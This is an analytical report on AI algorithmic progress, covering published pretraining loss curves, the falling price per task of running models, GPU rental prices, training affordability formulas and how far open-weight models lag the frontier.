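| Gundlach and colleagues | Architecture, optimisers, Chinchilla scaling | Data experiments, anything after 2023 | All tests at 128 tokens |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Seven changes to architecture and software, five of them tested in small models | Data, later training | Cheaper attention saved no compute in small models |
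| Patel and Han | Model recipes and web datasets | Tokenizers, synthetic data, later training | All runs at 2,048 tokens |
| Byrnes | All kinds of progress | New measurements | A separate category without a number |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Architecture, optimisers, software | Data | Attention windows of at most 2,560 tokens in 2025 |

At such lengths, more efficient attention can save little computation. In the largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained, with a width of 256, comparing tokens adds only about 4% to the rest of a layer's computation. The best direct measurement of a more efficient attention design is Kimi Linear's gain of 1.16× at 4,096 tokens, which would be about 2% of the reconstructed 3,360× on a logarithmic scale. Reducing the computation for long sequences can therefore account for a few per cent of measured pretraining progress at most. The largest gain came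 from a change in the opposite direction, the switch from LSTMs, which do the same amount of computation for every token, to Transformers, which do more per token as the text gets longer.

But loss on short texts hardly reflects the benefits of these methods. A test with 128 tokens of context can't measure a model's ability to read a whole code repository. Multi-query attention, for example, saved no training compute in its original experiments but made part of text generation 12 times as fast, because the model had far less stored data to reread. Byrnes notes that without such methods, long contexts would have needed so much memory that the chips would have spent almost all their time waiting. Most of the benefit of more efficient attention should therefore come in running models and in reinforcement learning, both of which are left out of estimates based on pretraining loss.

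## What developers' own loss curves show

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves for their successive models. These curves are more direct evidence about pretraining than estimates from released models, which depend on benchmark scores and often on guesses about compute, or controlled experiments, which use models far smaller than the leading ones. The curves show how well each model predicts text but not how much compute its training took, so on their own they can't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than more compute.

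### Why developers trust a private text

OpenAI tests its models on its internal source code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model of that name, quotes the model's developers calling this code their best held-out text (text the model has never trained on), because they know it isn't public. They also joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", referring to the single repository that holds the company's code.

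Public benchmarks are weaker evidence, because their questions can end up in the training data and developers can train for them. Loss on private code largely avoids these problems, and Lorica notes that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss also doesn't depend on how much reasoning text a model generates before answering. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

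But code is only one kind of text, and a developer can lower the loss on it by adding more code to the training data, without improving the model at anything else. Patel and Han used benchmarks instead of loss for a similar reason. OpenAI has almost certainly changed its training data since 2022, so part of the fall in its loss may come only from using data that more closely resembles the test.

### OpenAI's figures

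Pachocki released the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Most of the values below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 values are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's reply. The last column gives the perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

| Model or milestone | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
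|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.4 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to these data for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts the acceleration at roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The range is wide partly because the second line covers less than a year.

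Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the faster rate and in almost three years at the slower one. Pachocki also thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. How strongly the 2026 trend supports such forecasts depends on what caused it.

### Explanations for the acceleration

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a new base model, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply that research in several larger runs, using computing capacity it had not yet put into pretraining. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right but thinks METR should have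 included it in its analysis.

If gw is right, much of the fast decline is a one-time catch-up, and the average over the whole period is a better basis for forecasts. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and late 2026, when it was 0.76. That is about twice METR's earlier rate and a quarter of its later one.

The measurement may also be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact. The post is skeptical of this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small. It also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens contain more text and are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If the new tokens were 5% longer, GPT-4o's 0.904 would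 correspond to 0.861 per old token, a clear improvement on GPT-4 that is not visible in the published figures. A tokenizer change could have exaggerated the 2026 decline only if the newer tokens were shorter.

A rough calculation also suggests that something besides ordinary scaling was involved. GPT-4.5's developers said that OpenAI treated each major version number as a 100-fold increment. If they meant compute, the half-version step to GPT-4.5 was about a tenfold increase. That step lowered the loss by 0.034, from 0.91 to 0.876. At the same rate, a decline of 0.156 would take about 40,000 times as much effective compute within a single year, which is hard to believe. GPT-4.5's training may have used compute inefficiently, the training data may have become more similar to the test data, or newer methods may gain more from scale.

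### What compute figures would add

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. An invented example shows how much this would help. Suppose a developer has fitted one scaling curve to its old method and another to its new one, with compute C in units of 10²⁵ FLOP:

- Old method: loss = 0.5 + 0.40 × C^−0.1
- New method: loss = 0.5 + 0.36 × C^−0.1

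It trains a model by the old method with 10²⁵ FLOP and gets a loss of 0.90. Eighteen months later, it trains another by the new method with 10²⁶ FLOP and gets 0.786. The yearly compute-equivalent gain follows in three steps:

1. Find the compute the old method would need for a loss of 0.786. This is (0.40/0.286)¹⁰ ≈ 29 units, or 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Divide by the 10²⁶ FLOP that the new method used. The gain is 2.9×.
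3. Convert to a yearly rate. Over 18 months, 2.9× is 2.9^(12/18), or about 2.0× a year.

An outsider who knows the old curve and both losses, but not the compute of the later run, can't tell which of these cases is true:

| Compute of the later run | Gain from better methods | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29× | 9.4× |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9× | 2.0× |
| 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1× | 1× |

For the same reason, a flat loss curve doesn't prove that algorithms didn't improve. GPT-4o's loss was almost the same as GPT-4's, but if GPT-4o took a third of the compute to train, training efficiency rose about threefold.

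The calculation also depends on the floor, here 0.5. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one of four problems with his measure. The closer a model gets to the floor, the more compute the old method needs for the same small improvement, so an error in the floor can change the estimated gain considerably. Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations is too coarse for this calculation.

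### Anthropic's curve and the gains that loss misses

Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve, which runs from Claude 1 to recent internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's explanation, since Anthropic would have had less catching up to do.

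Kaplan then compares loss with capability. oaoage lists his figures, with capability on the AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
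| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. In this comparison, reinforcement learning and longer thinking together raised the score more than twice as much as better pretraining did.

Loss and capability trends have also changed speed at different times. The best ECI score began to rise faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. *Don't Worry About the Vase* concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup in three of four capability measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, which gives models only five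 attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching change in the ECI or in its own capability index. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers, which is that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens to solve a problem. Both indices allow long outputs, so better use of those tokens can raise scores while loss barely changes. If long reasoning contributed more to OpenAI's earlier models and pretraining more to its newer ones, capability could rise steadily even though loss did not fall steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, which received less review than its full reports.

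The timing also differs between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration in the ECI was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, a forecaster who counts the two accelerations as separate improvements will overestimate future progress.

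Loss is also a poor measure of how efficiently a model handles long contexts. For example, a curve of average loss would not show Kimi Linear's speedup at a million tokens.

### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measures, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. oaoage summarises Kaplan's three objections:

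- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can change the number through the way they set up training or format the test.
- A limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit but agree that developers could manipulate it. In their extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be very capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. Auditors would probably notice that, but they might find it harder to judge a company that switches to an unusual tokenizer or trains its model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next.

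Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers would keep finding better algorithms under a limit without using them to reach a lower loss. If a company later broke the limit, or other developers agreed to relax it, capability could jump. A limit would also make published loss curves less useful for measuring progress, because the loss could stay flat while the compute needed to reach it kept falling. Outsiders could follow that progress only if developers published the compute used for each run.

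## The falling price of using a model

More efficient methods reach users as lower prices. Customers usually pay by the token, but what matters to them is the price of a finished task:

price of a task = input tokens × price per input token + output tokens × price per output token

Estimates of how fast the price of using a model falls, at a fixed level of ability, range from 1.2× to 900× a year. Much of the spread comes from which models researchers compare and how short a period they study. Better algorithms account for only part of any fall.

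### What a token costs

Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters per token and runs on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak and rents for $2 an hour. Processing an input token takes about 80 billion operations. At 40% of its peak, the chip processes 5,000 input tokens a second, or 18 million an hour, so a million input tokens cost about $0.11. Generation is slower because the chip has to reload the parameters and the key-value cache at every step. If this limits the chip to 1,000 tokens a second across all users, a million output tokens cost $0.56, and the provider adds a margin to both costs.

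The price of using a model can fall for several reasons, and a price list doesn't separate them. Halving the number of active parameters halves the cost of reading the prompt, while a smaller cache mostly lowers the cost of generating the output. Cheaper chips lower both costs, and competition reduces the provider's margin.

A task can become more expensive even when the price per token falls. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, which costs half a cent. Its successor costs $2 per million but generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, which costs two cents. The task now costs four times as much, even though the price per token is a fifth of what it was.

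The number of tokens a model needs for a task can also fall. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting got the same score with 5 million. Even at three times the price per token, the newer model would have cost about a third as much.

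### The price of a fixed score

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, a measure that accounts for the number of tokens used. (Hans Gundlach also led the study on the origins of algorithmic progress.) They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website and multiplied the lowest available prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in software projects.

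For each benchmark, they fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where s is the model's score as a fraction and t is the time in years. The term with s allows for better models costing more, so β₂ shows how the price changes at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond it is about −1.67, and e^1.67 gives a fall of 5.3× a year. The main results leave out every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since a customer who cares about both would not buy it.

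| Yearly fall in price (90% interval) | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (0.7–32) |
| Best-value open models | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | too few models |
| All models | 3.8× (2.1–6.8) | 7.0× (3.7–13.2) | 1.6× (0.4–6.9) |
| All open models | 1.2× (0.6–2.4) | 2.7× (1.4–5.2) | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first row as 5× to 10× a year. The SWE-bench Verified figure is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in price.

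### What is left for algorithms

Anyone with the hardware can run an open model, so providers who charge much more than their costs soon lose customers. Prices of open models should therefore follow technical change more closely than those of closed models, which may also fall because a developer accepts less profit. Open-model prices fell 4.6× to 4.7× a year. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices gives 3.2× to 3.3× a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms in the broad sense, including better data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

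The hardware correction is slightly too large. It is based on a 30% annual drop in the cost of a given amount of computation, a factor of 1.43. But the title of the Epoch AI study cited for this figure gives a 30% annual improvement in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. With a factor of 1.3, algorithms would account for about 3.5× a year.

The choice of models matters far more. For all open models on GPQA Diamond, the price at a fixed score fell by only 1.2× a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that many developers aim for other things, such as speed or abilities the benchmark doesn't test. That is plausible, but it means the 3× describes the best deals on the market, not the typical model. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with a study of energy efficiency that found a 3.1× gain with hardware held fixed.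 That gain covers 2023 to 2025, so if it took two years, it is only about 1.8× a year.

Forecasters already rely on the 3× figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats inference efficiency as the ideal measure of progress and gives the 3.2× estimate half the weight in its pooled rate. Three other measures share the other half.

The rate also depends heavily on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, the price fell by 31× a year in the highest group and by 1.7× in the lowest. Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped the better models more. In the group scoring 40–60%, prices dropped suddenly overall but not among open models, which suggests that closed developers cut their margins. A high rate may not last long for any particular ability. At 31× a year, the price would fall about 30,000-fold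 in three years, and the slow decline in the lowest group gives little reason to expect that.

### Why Epoch AI's rates reach the hundreds

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports much faster declines. For each new record score on six benchmarks, Epoch AI listed the successively cheaper models that matched it and fitted a line to the logarithm of their prices. Prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×. The median rose to 200× when Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024.

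The method resembles Scher's for training compute and has a similar weakness, because a line can be based on very few models. The 900× rate, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, comes from four models released within seven months, from GPT-4o at $7.50 per million tokens to Microsoft's small Phi 4 at $0.12. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, and the yearly figure assumes it would have kept falling at the same pace. One of the lines with the slowest rate, 9×, is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU and covers 19 months.

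Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower numbers. They count the tokens a model uses, their data begin later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The first two probably explain little:

- Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which use the most tokens. It also checked six of its trends against the cost of whole evaluations. The largest difference was between 400× a year per token and 200× per evaluation.
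- Epoch AI's fastest declines began after January 2024, so they overlap with the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. Unusually rapid change in the market's first year can't be the cause.

The number of models and the starting points probably matter more. Each of Epoch AI's lines starts with a record-setting model, often sold at a high price, while the regression pools models at all levels. Gundlach and colleagues found 31× for their highest group, which is not far from Epoch AI's median of 50×. Small models may also do better on benchmarks than in real use, and Epoch AI notes that training with a benchmark in mind seems to have become more common since 2024.

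For a rough forecast, a price drop of 5× to 10× a year seems the better choice for ordinary abilities. A drop of 30× to 50× may fit the first year after a model sets a record.

List prices fall more slowly than the price of a fixed level of performance, because new models in a price tier are usually better than the old ones. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, which means they fall by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. A customer who always buys the latest mid-tier model gets most of the progress as higher quality rather than lower prices.

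### The best models cost more to run

While the price of reaching a given score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by 3× to 18× a year on the three benchmarks. Record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer, which outweighed the fall in token prices. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, but some models now cost thousands of dollars to test. In one extreme case, in 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

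Some of the apparent progress in ability comes from spending more to run the models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast benchmark scores rose with and without holding the cost of running the test fixed. For the best-value models, a score of 50% on GPQA Diamond would rise to about 79% in a year without the adjustment, but only to 66% at constant cost. They suggest that the difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks because mathematics and coding benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

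This also affects developers. If each attempt at a task costs more, a fixed budget for reinforcement learning pays for fewer attempts.

### From sparse attention to a lower price

DeepSeek's change of design in September 2025 offers an unusually direct view of how an architectural saving reaches customers. Apart from its sparse attention, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was much the same model as V3.1-Terminus and performed about as well. DeepSeek announced the model and a price cut of more than 50% together. The Decoder lists the prices per million tokens:

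| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.56 | $0.28 | 50% |
| Input already in the cache | $0.07 | $0.028 | 60% |
| Output | $1.68 | $0.42 | 75% |

*DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, from DeepLearning.AI, also reports a saving of more than half in running costs and much faster processing of long inputs.

The price cut doesn't follow the technical saving closely, however. Sparse attention saves the most on long inputs, but DeepSeek charged the same rate per token at every length. These two requests show the effect:

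- A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 became 2.9 times cheaper. The model selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens, so at this length it selects all of them and sparse attention saves nothing.
- A document of 100,000 tokens with an answer of 2,000 became only 2.1 times cheaper, although sparse attention saves a lot here.

DeepSeek may have spread its savings on long requests across all customers, or accepted a lower margin to attract new ones. The prices alone don't show how much each contributed, so the 50–75% cut is not a measure of the algorithmic gain.

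DeepSeek's prices over a longer period show why price comparisons have to hold quality fixed. In 2024 the company charged $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output with its V2 model, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, another DeepLearning.AI article. V3.2-Exp cost more than V2 even after the cut, but it was also far more capable.

### Charging for long inputs

A flat rate per token suits the provider only if long inputs cost about as much per token as short ones, which isn't the case with full attention. In a standard model of width 4,096, reading a prompt of 131,072 tokens takes 3.4 times as many operations per token as reading one of 4,096 tokens. If sparse attention cuts the comparisons between tokens sixfold at the longer length, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and a flat rate matches the provider's costs much more closely.

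Providers can also charge more above a certain length. One of the 2024 price lists in *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* had a 50% discount for inputs and outputs under 128,000 tokens, so long requests cost twice as much per token. Where a provider had several prices, Epoch AI used only the one for the shortest context, so its rates are weak evidence of how fast long inputs have become cheaper.

For agents, the price of cached input can matter more than either, because an agent sends its whole history to the model again at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens, the input at DeepSeek's 2025 prices would cost $1.40 if the service processed everything again each time, but about $0.17 if it reused stored results after the first step. Caching would therefore cut the input cost about eightfold with the same model and number of tokens.

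### From the frontier to a home computer

Falling costs also let people run capable models on their own hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag depends on the measure:

| Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 |
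| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 |

A graphics card's memory limits the size of the model it can run. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes, or 29.8 gibibytes in the binary units that software reports. Epoch AI set aside 6.6 gibibytes for a key-value cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 gibibytes for other software. The rest can hold a model of roughly 40 billion parameters if each parameter is compressed to about half a byte.

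A reasoning model would have to be smaller than that calculation suggests, because it may write 20,000 tokens before it finishes. Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then take 15 gibibytes, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Designs with a smaller cache, such as hybrids with linear attention, would allow a larger model. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The longest lag in the table, which is based on users' own judgements, is consistent with that concern.

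The estimate was unchanged on Epoch AI's website in October 2026, but the newest models in it date from August 2025. More recent evidence covers open models of any size, most of which are far too large for a home computer. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed closed models by an average of four months on the ECI, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

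Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. If GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models, the total lag would be close to two years, much longer than Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Osman's is a practitioner's forecast about a leading open model, while Epoch AI's is a measurement on mostly short questions. Still, today's best agents may take longer to run at home than Epoch AI's 2025 figure would imply.

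Epoch AI argues in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that new frontier abilities will probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, which limits what rules for the leading developers can achieve.

### Scarce chips

Hardware does not always get cheaper. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, writes that the price of compute had historically dropped by around 30% a year, but then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Reports from later in the year mostly point the same way:

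- In June, CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) put one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 at $2.35 an hour, up from $1.70, and said that providers had sold out of chips for hire at short notice.
- On 1 October the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21%, as Scott (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*.
- In mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

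By late November, the direction of GPU rental prices was less clear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported weekly increases for the H100, H200 and B200 and a fall only for the newer B300. These sources mix long contracts, advertised rates and estimated prices, so they can't be combined into one trend.

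Higher rental prices for compute offset part of the algorithmic gain. If better methods cut the computation for a task threefold in a year and compute gets 30% cheaper, the cost of running the task falls by a factor of 4.3. If compute instead gets 40% more expensive, roughly the rise in H100 contract prices, the cost falls by a factor of only 2.1.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, because of better software and probably also chips with faster memory. Even so, Epoch AI found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

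Better algorithms may contribute to the scarcity. Todd estimates that an H100, which costs about $2 an hour, can run around ten GPT-5-level AI workers. If future models could fully replace people who work remotely, he argues, companies would bid up the price of chips until it approached the value of that work, with white-collar wages at about $50 an hour. Users would then get more from each operation but pay much more for it.

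## When training a given capability becomes affordable

A customer who rents a model depends on a provider, who can raise the price, refuse service or block certain uses. Training your own model avoids this, but the first developer to reach a new capability may have spent $100 million on the training run. A simple formula estimates how long the cost takes to fall within a smaller budget:

years until affordable = ln(first cost / budget) / ln(a × h)

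Here a is the factor by which better algorithms cut the required compute each year, and h is the factor by which compute per dollar grows each year. For a budget of $100,000, the cost has to fall 1,000-fold. If a is 10 and h is 1.4, the cost falls 14-fold a year, so the wait is ln 1,000 / ln 14 ≈ 2.6 years.

A budget of $100 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on chips that rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is close to Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-5. A budget of $100,000 pays for about 7 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

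*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, which gives an h of 1.4. Epoch AI's estimate of a 30% annual improvement gives 1.3. If compute became 40% more expensive every year, roughly the rise in H100 contract prices in early 2026, h would be about 0.7.

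| Algorithmic gain per year | Years with h = 1.4 | Years with h = 1.3 | Years with h = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.8 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| 10× | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 20× | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 60× | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The 3× rate comes from the losses of models up to 2023, and 10× is Anson Ho's best guess for all training compute. The other two rates are Scher's forecast and his weighted mean for catch-up progress.

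Some actual costs have fallen more slowly than any of these rates imply. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8× a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2× a year. Karpathy's $73 replacement for GPT-2 implies about 2.5× a year. All three rates include the effect of cheaper hardware, yet they are below the 4.2× in the formula's slowest case (h = 1.4). At these rates, a 1,000-fold fall would take between five and seven and a half years. But easy targets tend to give low rates, so the cost of newer capabilities may well fall faster.

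### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and apply equally to large and small runs. Even if a = 3, algorithmic improvements have to cut the required compute about 200-fold in 4.8 years, because hardware contributes only a factor of five in that time. Some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, so a developer with 7 × 10²² FLOP may not get the full reduction.

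It also counts only the final training run, and a company that can afford the run may be far from able to afford the whole project. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho notes that AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, even smaller ones such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy some of what the leaders do. At this scale, staff cost even more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, so the $100,000 run costs less than four months of one salary.

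If the small company also doubles its budget every year, the wait at an algorithmic gain of 10× falls from 2.6 to 2.1 years, the same as with a gain of 20× and a fixed budget.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. In their model, hardware turns an investment in dollars into a number of operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given investment produces better performance, which they call the performance effect.

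They illustrate this with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, nobody can train a model with some new capability. After one round of improvements the large developer can, after another the company can, and eventually the individual can too. By then, the large developer has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can afford. Wider access therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the leader's advantage is shrinking.

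The same applies to dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter most of these first, which gives them and governments some time to prepare before others catch up. A leading developer could use its better model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped design.

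The lead can shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra investment barely improves them and everyone else catches up. General-purpose models show little sign of such a ceiling so far.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, everyone has the same methods, and people use only models they train themselves. They then relax these assumptions. AI companies' investment grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest, and leading developers now publish much less about their methods. Both changes widen their lead. Spending has kept growing since. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion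 in just the third quarter of 2026. Released models narrow the lead, because people who could never pay for the training run can download the result.

### How far open models trail

Open models provide a test of both effects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones, including one based on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the cybersecurity performance of the leading open model, GLM-5.3, with that of earlier closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a separate estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons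 over time.

| Measure | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| ECI, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Cybersecurity, AISI's tests | 2026 | 4–7 months, previously 6–10 | The Decoder |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
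| The same index, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |

Open models reach each capability level within months of the leading models, but they don't overtake them. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average and never less than four. It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing, because the lag on the ECI rose by a month while the lag AISI measured in cybersecurity fell.

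The figures also depend on when you measure. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

These lags are shorter than those the formula gives. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget and neither budget changes. With h at 1.4, the follower needs 19 months to reach the leader's present level if algorithms improve 3× a year, 10 months at 10×, 8 at 20× and 6 at 60×. Growing budgets explain part of the difference. If the follower triples its spending every year, the wait at 10× falls to about 7 months.

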